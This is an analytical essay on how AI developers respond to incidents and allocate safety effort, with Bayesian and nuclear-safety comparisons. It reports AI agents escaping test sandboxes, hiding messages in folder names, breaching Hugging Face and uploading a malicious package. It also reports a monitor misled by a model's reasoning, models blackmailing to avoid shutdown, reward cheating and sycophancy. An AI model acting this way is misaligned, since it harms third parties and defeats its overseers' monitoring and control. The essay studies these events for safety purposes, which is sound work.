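A *safety framework* is a company's policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and what to do once a model has them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a "High" threshold, quoted in the online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. A model reaches the weapons threshold if it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. It reaches the AI research threshold if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

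In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities, the level above "High", in a new model. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework had committed the company to pause development at that point while it worked out further safeguards. OpenAI had therefore decided how to respond while the danger still seemed remote, which is how risk-based allocation should work.

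The list is selective, though. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Fraud is an old crime, and emotional dependence on a chatbot builds up slowly, so neither fits well. Competition between AI companies, which the experts placed in their top five, doesn't fit well either, because no test of a model can measure it. A threshold needs a test, but this requirement favours dangers that are easy to measure over large ones that are not.

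OpenAI reserves its main list for areas with mature tests, and it put some other dangers on a second list, for research. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that these included models that can conceal their abilities, evade safeguards, copy themselves or prevent their own shutdown. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents evaded its safeguards and broke into Hugging Face. The company had foreseen this kind of danger but kept it off the main list.

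Laws have since widened the range of risks that OpenAI must address. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in places such as California and the European Union, also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control.

### The flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, the new signal weakened an existing one that had limited flattery. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began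 restoring the old version the next day.

OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but no test before launch measured it. The tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned malicious users. The company also tested for deception and invented facts, but mainly to track progress. Some expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because the other tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it.

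OpenAI added tests for sycophancy, which would catch a repeat, but its response went further. It promised to treat deception, invented facts, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, and to act on testers' judgement even when the numbers looked good. Relying on that judgement could catch a failure that nobody has yet thought to measure.

In response, OpenAI announced new tests only for sycophancy, not for the related risk of emotional reliance. It had researchers studying that risk, but their work was not part of the launch process. OpenAI did say that people's use of ChatGPT for personal advice would become a larger part of its safety work.

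### Parental controls after a lawsuit

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him on methods of self-harm. OpenAI announced parental controls on 2 September (Yu, 2025, *OpenAI announces ChatGPT parental controls following family's lawsuit*) and launched them on 29 September (OpenAI, 2025, *Introducing parental controls*). Parents can link their account to their child's, set hours when the child cannot use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if the child may be in distress.

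The danger was known before the lawsuit against OpenAI. In May, the company had named mental health and emotional over-reliance as safety concerns, and it already tested how its models answered questions about suicide. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (2025) notes that the suit followed several other reports of harmful behaviour by heavy chatbot users. Ten months earlier, Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI over her son's death. The lawsuit against OpenAI added little evidence that the risk existed, but it gave the company a strong reason to act quickly.

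The parental controls address only part of the problem. They take effect only if a parent or teenager sends an invitation and the other accepts, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to bring parental controls in ChatGPT after California teen’s suicide* (2025). A teenager who is hiding distress from a parent can refuse, and the controls don't help adults. However, OpenAI also announced other changes after the suit and later tried to reach more people. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes a planned feature that would let adults name a trusted contact.

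Families' engagement with the controls, which OpenAI calls "encouraging", is a poor measure of harm prevented. The families most willing to link their accounts may be those where a troubled teenager would have talked to a parent anyway.

### A repair that failed the same day

OpenAI first responded to its escaping agents with a narrow fix, which failed before the agents reached Hugging Face. The agents had found a way to use Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages to their sandboxes, to post messages to each other and reach the internet. On 4 July 2026, their activity crashed the service.

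The next day, OpenAI's security team opened an investigation. It blocked one known way of gaining extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. The company had finished by 8 July and restarted its hacking tests. That day, agents found another way onto the internet and rebuilt the board by hiding messages in the names of folders. By 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

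The security team had repaired a crashed service that had a security hole. The team did not know that agents were cheating on their tests and helping one another cheat, although another team had seen some of this in late May. Closing one hole did little good because thousands of agents were looking for others.

The later changes are much broader, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out work on infrastructure, monitoring, training and emergency response. Automated monitors now read the written reasoning of OpenAI's most capable models whenever those models use tools in tests or in *reinforcement learning* (training by trial and reward). OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That rule does not depend on what the next failure looks like. Other measures respond more directly to the breach. For example,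 OpenAI is training agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, after one agent dropped its objections to an attack because another had posted "GO".

Many of the better measures already existed. OpenAI was monitoring the written reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate benefits from hindsight, because the investigators had tuned their monitoring to the kinds of behaviour involved. OpenAI also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. The company had protected its customers better than its own laboratory, and the bills that exempt testing leave the same gap.

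The tests themselves were an attempt to measure a danger in advance, but they led to another. OpenAI used the results to choose safeguards before releasing its models, and it had removed the usual protections to see the models' full ability. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

The breach also makes it harder to judge whether the framework works. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company paused some training for two weeks after the breach to strengthen its infrastructure, monitoring and alignment training. It held back a larger run until 28 August. But according to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and also cited the hacking abilities of its unreleased Astra model. Both explanations may be true. The breach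 and the Astra finding came within weeks of each other, so it is impossible to tell from the pause whether OpenAI would have followed its framework without an embarrassing incident.

### When one company's incident warns another

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it reported three break-ins to real systems. In August it found a fourth, from January, that nobody had noticed for about seven months. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In this case a salient incident was useful evidence, because it led another company to look for failures it did not know it had.

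*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers four incidents in hacking exercises built by the same outside company. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercises and left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

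Anthropic's first explanation, in July, was that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. If that were the whole cause, checking the connection before each test would be enough to prevent a repeat. But when researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had explained away inconvenient evidence and pursued their task recklessly. It had reported milder forms of both faults in earlier models, but its pre-release tests had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed evidence about whether the systems were real.

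It has now added one, along with a broader test in which a model gets an ordinary programming job that it cannot finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The table shows how often six models misbehaved in simulations of each kind.

| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempted escape during ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
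| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The right-hand column suggests that a broader test could have exposed the problem earlier, since three older models tried to escape in about half or more of their runs. The two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, do much better on that measure. In the hacking exercise, they do better than Mythos 5 but no better than the older models. All these figures call for caution, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the tests were simulations, which a model may recognise.

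Anthropic had begun some of its safety work before the July incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in April because staff thought the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. The same month, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about four weeks and found problems in more than 10% of them. Many of these problems let a model earn rewards by cheating, which Anthropic considers a major cause of misbehaviour. But the security drive missed evaluations, especially those that other companies ran, and Anthropic learned from the July incidents that it had not anticipated this danger.

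They also exposed a weakness in monitoring, a remedy that OpenAI was expanding. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only what had happened, the monitor flagged about 50%. OpenAI's monitors look at actions as well as reasoning, so they may not have this weakness. A company that studied only the Hugging Face breach, where reading the reasoning worked well, would have had little reason to check whether reasoning could mislead its monitors.

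### Training for the test

A company can also make a narrow fix to the model itself. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic placed AI models in fictional dilemmas where they could achieve a goal only by doing harm. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* stressed that the company knew of no such case in real use. The obvious remedy was to train models on many similar dilemmas until they stopped choosing the harmful action.

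*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared this remedy with others. The researchers started with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three tests covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They then trained it on different sets of examples, measuring the size of each set in tokens (words or pieces of words).

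| Training examples | Size | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI behaving well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI also discussing its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

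Showing the model about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in nearly identical situations helped surprisingly little, while adding reasons helped far more. The last set of examples was the least like the tests, since a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. It still matched the best result with about 1/28 of the data. The quality of the explanations seems to have mattered most. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's statement of its values.

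Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit of many other situations, where the advice examples produced the best overall score. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

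This kind of narrow fix can remove a warning sign while leaving most of the underlying problem in place, because a model that has practised for the test will pass it. Kutasov and colleagues still think direct training is sensible for a narrow fault, such as a particular trick for getting round a model's safeguards. But it is hard to know which faults are narrow. After Anthropic reported progress on blackmail, researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog explored a wider range of simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human go-between.

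The new tests based on the 2026 break-ins carry the same risk. They can show whether a model would repeat those incidents only as long as nobody trains models on close copies of them.

### A delay without an incident

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced a precautionary delay that he said "was not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic had postponed the *pretraining* of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the AI industry should slow down enough to manage its risks, but not stop.

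By the four tests, the delay is the least incident-led of the companies' decisions. No single failure came just before it, and better security and alignment would help against many dangers. It also concerns competition between developers, which rarely appears in incident records. But the summer's incidents may still have influenced it by raising Anthropic's standards. In August, the company had written that the incidents made better cybersecurity defences even more urgent than it had believed, and security was one of the two main reasons for the delay.

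Outsiders also have to take the company's word for its motives. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) notes that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when the company had a strong reason to look responsible. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had merely reached a natural gap between training runs. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

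Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. A less conspicuous measure in the same essay might have a larger effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. Lifland's model suggests that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These estimates leave out whatever Anthropic's staff achieve in six weeks of work on security and alignment, which was the delay's stated purpose.

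### How much staff time each danger gets

Decisions like these are easier to see than how the companies assign staff day to day, which they disclose little about. In its account of the July breach, OpenAI wrote that it had redirected staff to security, safety and alignment, but didn't say how many. Anthropic reported moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy during its spring security drive. That figure combines three kinds of work, and reliability may have little to do with safety. It also leaves out the researchers who moved and doesn't show how many people work on biological weapons, loss of control or harm to vulnerable users.

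Published research is easier to count, but a company may publish a lot about a danger that few of its staff work on, and keep most of its security work secret. The timing of Anthropic's drive is more informative than its size. The company set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its old work, and most teams had met them by early summer, shortly before anyone at Anthropic discovered the break-ins.

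## When is it right to act on an incident?

Anthropic was right to search its own records after OpenAI's breach, because it had little idea how often its models broke out of tests. By contrast, news of another cloned-voice fraud gives a bank little reason to change its defences, because the bank already knows that such calls are common.

### How far one incident should move an estimate

Suppose that incidents of some kind happen independently of one another, at a steady but unknown yearly rate. Statisticians call this a *Poisson process*, and they often describe beliefs about the rate with a *gamma distribution*. It has two parameters, a and b, and represents about as much knowledge as having seen a incidents in b years, so the expected rate is a / b. After n incidents in a further t years, Bayes' rule gives

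expected rate = (a + n) / (b + t)

This is because the gamma distribution gives each possible rate λ a weight proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ), and the probability of n incidents in t years is proportional to λ^n × e^(−tλ). Multiplying the two produces another gamma distribution, with a + n and b + t in place of a and b.

Suppose two people both expect one incident every ten years, but the first has little evidence for that estimate and the second bases it on a long record.

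| Belief before the year starts | Expected rate | After a year with no incident | After a year with one incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (a = 0.5, b = 5) | 0.10 a year | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| Strong (a = 10, b = 100) | 0.10 a year | 0.099 | 0.109 |

The incident multiplies the first person's estimate by two and a half and raises the second's by about 9%. It surprised both equally, since each would have put the chance of at least one incident that year at about 9%. The second person's estimate changes less only because it is based on more earlier evidence.

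If each incident costs $100 million, a measure that removes 2% of the expected harm was worth $200,000 a year to both people before the incident. Afterwards it is worth $500,000 a year to the first person and about $218,000 to the second. At a price of $300,000 a year, the first should now buy it and the second should not. So a first failure of a new technology can justify a large change, but another failure of a well-known kind cannot, unless it reveals something new about the cause. The larger reaction should also fade. After nine more years without an incident, both estimates return to 0.10 incidents a year, because both people expected one incident in ten years.

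Real cases usually fall between the two. A training example from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission starts with industry experience equivalent to 1.58 losses of outside power in about 44 years. A single loss in 9.2 years at one plant then raises that plant's estimated rate from 0.036 to 0.049 losses a year, an increase of about a third.

A long record is less informative when the technology keeps changing. If only a twentieth of the second person's record still applies to current systems, ten incidents in 100 years count as only half an incident in five years, and the strong belief becomes the weak one. AI companies replace their models often, which is a reason to be ready to revise beliefs about those models.

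The formula is easy to misuse, though. If there are 100 kinds of rare disaster, each with a 1% chance a year, at least one will happen in 63% of years. Someone who starts a fresh calculation for whichever one has just happened, ignoring the earlier years when it didn't, will overreact most of the time. It is also easy to overcount incidents that share a cause. Anthropic's four break-ins all came from misconfigured exercises built by one company. Counting them as four independent events in one year would raise the weak estimate to 0.75, rather than to 0.25 if they were counted as one.

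### How aviation and nuclear power learn from failures

The formula only counts incidents, but an investigation can find out why one happened. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents but has no power to regulate. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) attribute companies' willingness to cooperate to this separation of investigation from regulation and to the board's insulation from politics. Companies that take part also get access to what the investigators learn.

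Smaller problems go to a reporting system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the names of the people who report, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use the reports to punish them. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and calculates how close each failure came to a disaster. In its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, analysts look for *precursors*, events that could have been steps towards damage to a reactor's core. They start with a model of the combinations of failures that would damage the core. They mark whatever failed in the real event as failed, assume everything else is as reliable as usual, and calculate the chance of core damage.

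Suppose a storm cuts off a nuclear plant's outside power while one of its two emergency generators is under repair. The core is in danger only if the other generator fails (1 in 50), a steam-driven pump fails (1 in 20), and nobody restores power in time (1 in 10). These invented probabilities multiply to a score of 1 in 10,000. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* generally counts an event scoring above 1 in a million as a precursor, and one above 1 in 1,000 as a significant precursor.

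Nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Screening removed 141 of them, and the NRC identified ten precursors for the year. In one, a faulty part in a ventilation system had disabled an emergency generator at the Catawba plant in South Carolina for up to 274 days. No emergency occurred, so a record of accidents would not have included it.

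The scores matter more than the count. Of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, two losses of outside power account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each contributed about 67 times as much as each of the other 72. The count was also misleading around 1980. In *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, Sattison (2004) reports 169 precursors for 1969 to 1979 and an estimate of 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 years of reactor operation. For 1980 and 1981, the yearly number of precursors was almost twice as high, but the estimated risk was about 14 times lower. According to the NRC, the estimate for 1969 to 1979 included three major events, one of which was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which damaged a core.

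A precursor can be a warning that nobody uses. In September 1977 a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. Eighteen months later a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The NRC programme that scores precursors did not exist until after that accident, and even an accurate score might not have helped. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives the Davis-Besse event a score of 1 in 1,000, the lowest that counts as significant, and gives an instrument failure at another plant in 1978 a score of 3 in 10. But the same list shows relief valves of various kinds sticking open in four other events before the accident, one of them at the reactor that later melted.

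Sattison argues that such a programme should rank types of precursor by how often they occur as well as by their scores. He attributes the omission partly to Three Mile Island. The urgent question in 1979 was whether similar accidents were about to happen, so a programme for finding unfamiliar dangers began by looking for a repeat of that accident.

### Which of these conditions AI lacks

The nuclear programme works because its analysts learn of nearly every event. The law requires plants to report events, inspectors work permanently on site, and the penalties for hiding an event are severe. The analysts are independent of the staff who license reactors. They give plant owners 30 days to comment on a finding before completing it, and owners then use it to improve their operations. The analysts look for causes that many events share. Among precursors with inspection findings, the most likely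 causes were inadequate procedures and failures to correct known problems.

AI companies have plenty of events to study, but nobody outside can check that they report what they find. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the main accounts of their own break-ins. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, who identified other gaps: definitions of an incident conflict, companies rarely rehearse their response plans, and the government institutes that understand the models best have no enforcement power.

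The risk model is the hardest part to copy. Nuclear engineers know what they are trying to prevent and most of the steps that lead to it. To score the Hugging Face breach, an analyst would need the probability that agents looking for a test's answers would have gone on to do something far worse, and the probability that some defence would have stopped them. Nobody has a tested model of either. But the first nuclear models were also crude, using one set of diagrams for each of two reactor types and considering only four ways for an accident to begin. Even rough scores for AI near misses could separate a harmless glitch from an event in which a single piece of luck prevented serious harm.

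### Should rules wait for evidence?

Some researchers and politicians want AI rules to be based on observed harm. In 2024 seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani, wrote that if governments choose policies that commit them heavily, the risks those policies address "should meet a high evidentiary standard". Gavin Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed California's SB 1047. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI is meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate. Doubts about evidence can also count against rules on present harms. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at Stanford, has said there is too little evidence of discrimination by AI to justify acting on it.

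In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that requiring strong evidence before regulating delays the rules that would produce that evidence. They distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind and a required nutrition label is the second. Lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone rules of the first kind, but it is a reason to adopt the second kind sooner. They list 15 measures of the second kind, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

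They also argue that the existing evidence is skewed, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are easier to measure than others. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on the tenth.

Their historical argument is weaker. They show that tobacco and oil companies called for more evidence in order to delay regulation, and that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that their article did not disclose. This is a reason to check such calls carefully, but it does not make them wrong. By the time of their 1965 tobacco example, the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was denying evidence that already existed. Choosing examples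 only from disasters that happened also leaves out false alarms.

*Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, points out that geologists expected Mount St. Helens to erupt in 1980, although it had been quiet for over a century. The example shows that a forecast doesn't need a recent disaster behind it. But the geologists knew how volcanoes work and that this one had erupted before, and neither kind of knowledge exists for an AI catastrophe.

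The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani's group also supports incident reporting and monitoring, but doesn't say what regulators should do about either. Newsom later accepted compulsory incident reports when he signed SB 53. The main disagreement is over measures like compulsory outside audits, which SB 1047 included and Casper and colleagues count as ways of gathering evidence. They call the downside of registering models practically negligible. That is plausible for one form, but reporting duties accumulate. Wei and Heim note that 22 US agencies have created at least 45 requirements to report cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates, and that this fragmentation makes the data harder to combine. They have not compared the costs and benefits of incident reporting for AI.

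### Using a crisis, and shrugging one off

Since policy windows close quickly, many advocates prepare proposals in advance and wait for an incident to create support. A law prepared this way can be better than one written in a hurry. In 1962 Congress was considering a drug bill that had grown out of hearings on high prices. The bill gained support after news that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused thousands of birth defects abroad. The law that passed required companies to prove that drugs are effective as well as safe. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so the effectiveness requirement dealt with a different problem from the one in the news.

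A crisis can also help a bad proposal become law. Alarm leaves less time for scrutiny, and laws are hard to repeal. Patients who miss out because a drug arrives late are much less visible than the children whom thalidomide harmed. Supporters of a policy prepared before the incident still need to show that the incident revealed a larger risk, or that the policy would work better than people had thought.

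Waiting for a warning also works only if people recognise it. OpenAI's security team first treated its agents' activity as a service crash. Many people found Bing Chat's threats funny. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger launch, used the phrase *normalization of deviance* to describe how people come to accept a fault because it hasn't yet led to anything terrible.

A harmless incident is partly good news because it lowers the estimated share of incidents that end in disaster, but it can still raise the expected rate of disasters. Suppose the person with the weak belief, who expects 0.10 escapes by AI agents a year, also thinks that one escape in ten turns into a disaster, and holds this about as firmly as if they had seen one disaster in ten escapes. They expect 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.010, disasters a year. A harmless escape raises the expected number of escapes to 0.25 a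 year and lowers the share that end in disaster to 1 in 11. The expected rate of disasters more than doubles, to 0.023 a year.

The person with the strong belief already knows how often escapes happen. If they know little about how dangerous escapes are, their estimate that 1 in 10 ends in disaster might carry only as much weight as one observed escape. A single harmless case then halves that estimate to 1 in 20, and their expected rate of disasters falls from 0.010 to about 0.005. Relief is therefore reasonable when the frequency was known and the severity was not. With new AI agents, people knew little about either, and the good news about severity may not apply to more capable models. A failed escape can look amateurish and do little damage because the model is weak.

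### Which reports would reveal unseen risks

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries and identified seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system for AI would have to make. The last column of the table applies those choices to estimating harm that has not happened yet.

| Design choice | Main options | Most useful for estimating unseen risks |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning, because fear of punishment reduces reports |
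| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims, outsiders; a regulator or another body | Several channels that overlap |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Any, if the labels stay consistent |
| How far the danger developed | Hazards, near misses or actual harm | Hazards and near misses |
| Enforcement | Compulsory or voluntary | Compulsory for severe harm, voluntary for the rest |
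| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, so that investigators can ask questions |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audits or penalties | Sharing, so that analysts can pool cases |

Near misses probably matter most, because there are so many of them. By one medical estimate, there are up to 300 for every event that causes harm. If the ratio for AI were also 300 to one, a company with 60 near misses a year could expect a harmful event about once every five years, even if it had never had one. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, and it may differ between a chatbot and an agent with access to a company's servers. To find it, people would have to report both near misses and harm to the same reporting system.

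When two reporting channels overlap, the overlap can be used to estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose users report 60 incidents and employees report 40, with 20 on both lists. Users reported half of the incidents that employees did. If they also reported half of all incidents, there were about 120, and 40 went unreported. The method fails if both groups notice the same dramatic cases, so it would work poorly on public AI databases that all rely on the news. Coverage is much better in aviation, where one study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's records, which draw on the main reporting system and at least ten others.

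Mandatory reporting gives a more complete count of severe harm, but companies look for exemptions. Some American states exempted thefts of encrypted data, and companies then didn't report these thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole received 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. The testing exemptions in recent AI bills could create a similar gap in reporting.

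Voluntary reports could cover near misses, as The Future Society recommends. They work best when the body that collects them can't punish anyone, so the AI institutes' lack of enforcement powers might be an advantage, as it was for NASA. But when American regulators copied NASA's aviation reporting system for railways, again with NASA running it, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, so they may behave more like the railways than the airlines.

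None of the seven choices covers how much people use the systems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can divide the number of precursors by years of reactor operation, but a count of AI near misses gives only n in the formula. To estimate a rate, companies would also have to report t, such as how many hours their agents worked and with what access.

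## What would risk-based allocation change in AI safety?

AI companies don't yet report enough for anyone to calculate how often most failures happen, but break-even analysis can still show how much a budget would have to reduce risk to be worth spending. The main funders of AI safety expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. For a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion, that spending breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance by 1.85 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, and each life is valued at $7 million, the loss is $7 trillion and a cut of about 0.026 percentage points is enough.

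Whether the spending breaks even depends as much on the size of the catastrophe as on its probability. The experts in the Delphi survey gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, or about 4.7% a year. At that probability, the funders would have to remove 39% of the risk to break even against a $100 billion loss, which would be hard, but only about 0.6% to break even against a million deaths. If the experts' figure is ten times too high, the yearly chance is about 0.43%. The spending then could not break even against a $100 billion loss even if it removed the whole risk, while against a million deaths it would need to remove 6%.

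### Spending to prevent extinction

Some economists think the budget should be far larger. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000.

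In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, and then AI either kills everyone or does not. The chance of extinction is 1% if they spend nothing. Half of that risk is beyond anyone's power to remove, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. If they spend a share s of GDP every year, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × e^(−6.93s)

The best share is 15.8% of GDP a year, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%, and if it starts at 0.1%, the best share is zero. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different inputs, in which the best share averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in the other third. All these results ignore future generations. Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present population raises the baseline share to 29.5%.

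These shares look too high given Jones's own value of a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP comes to about $13,400 per person a year, or $134,000 over the decade, and lowers each person's chance of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. The March 2025 draft seems to compare spending over a ten-year period with a value of life measured in single years of consumption. With both in the same units, the first dollar in the baseline case buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best share is zero. The simulated shares would also fall, because they come from the same equation.

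Some spending may still be justified. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion, so one year's $1.85 billion breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 1.8 million. On Jones's curve, it would lower the chance by about 1 in 4.4 million. But he set the curve by guessing what a whole year's GDP would achieve, and the first few billion dollars in a small field may achieve much more per dollar. The $1.85 billion would be worth spending if it were about two and a half times as effective as the curve implies. Nobody has measured how effective the first few billion dollars would be, which matters far more to a donor than the best share of GDP to spend.

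*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, also finds that society should be willing to give up a large share of its consumption to avoid the danger, at least 10% every year even at the low estimates of risk they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". However, their figure is what society should be willing to pay to make certain that AI turns out well. They would need to know how much research can reduce the risk before calling the present budget too small.

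### An ordinary cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies the rules that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. It leaves out future generations because giving them overwhelming weight would justify sacrifices that voters would never accept.

In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, by 0.1 percentage points in that decade. This would reduce the average American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation.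 At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is still more than the package's expected cost.

It would still pass if it lowered the chance by only 0.062 percentage points, but both that figure and the 0.1 points are hard to check. Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1 points by imagining a large number of worlds that fit the present evidence and judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate.

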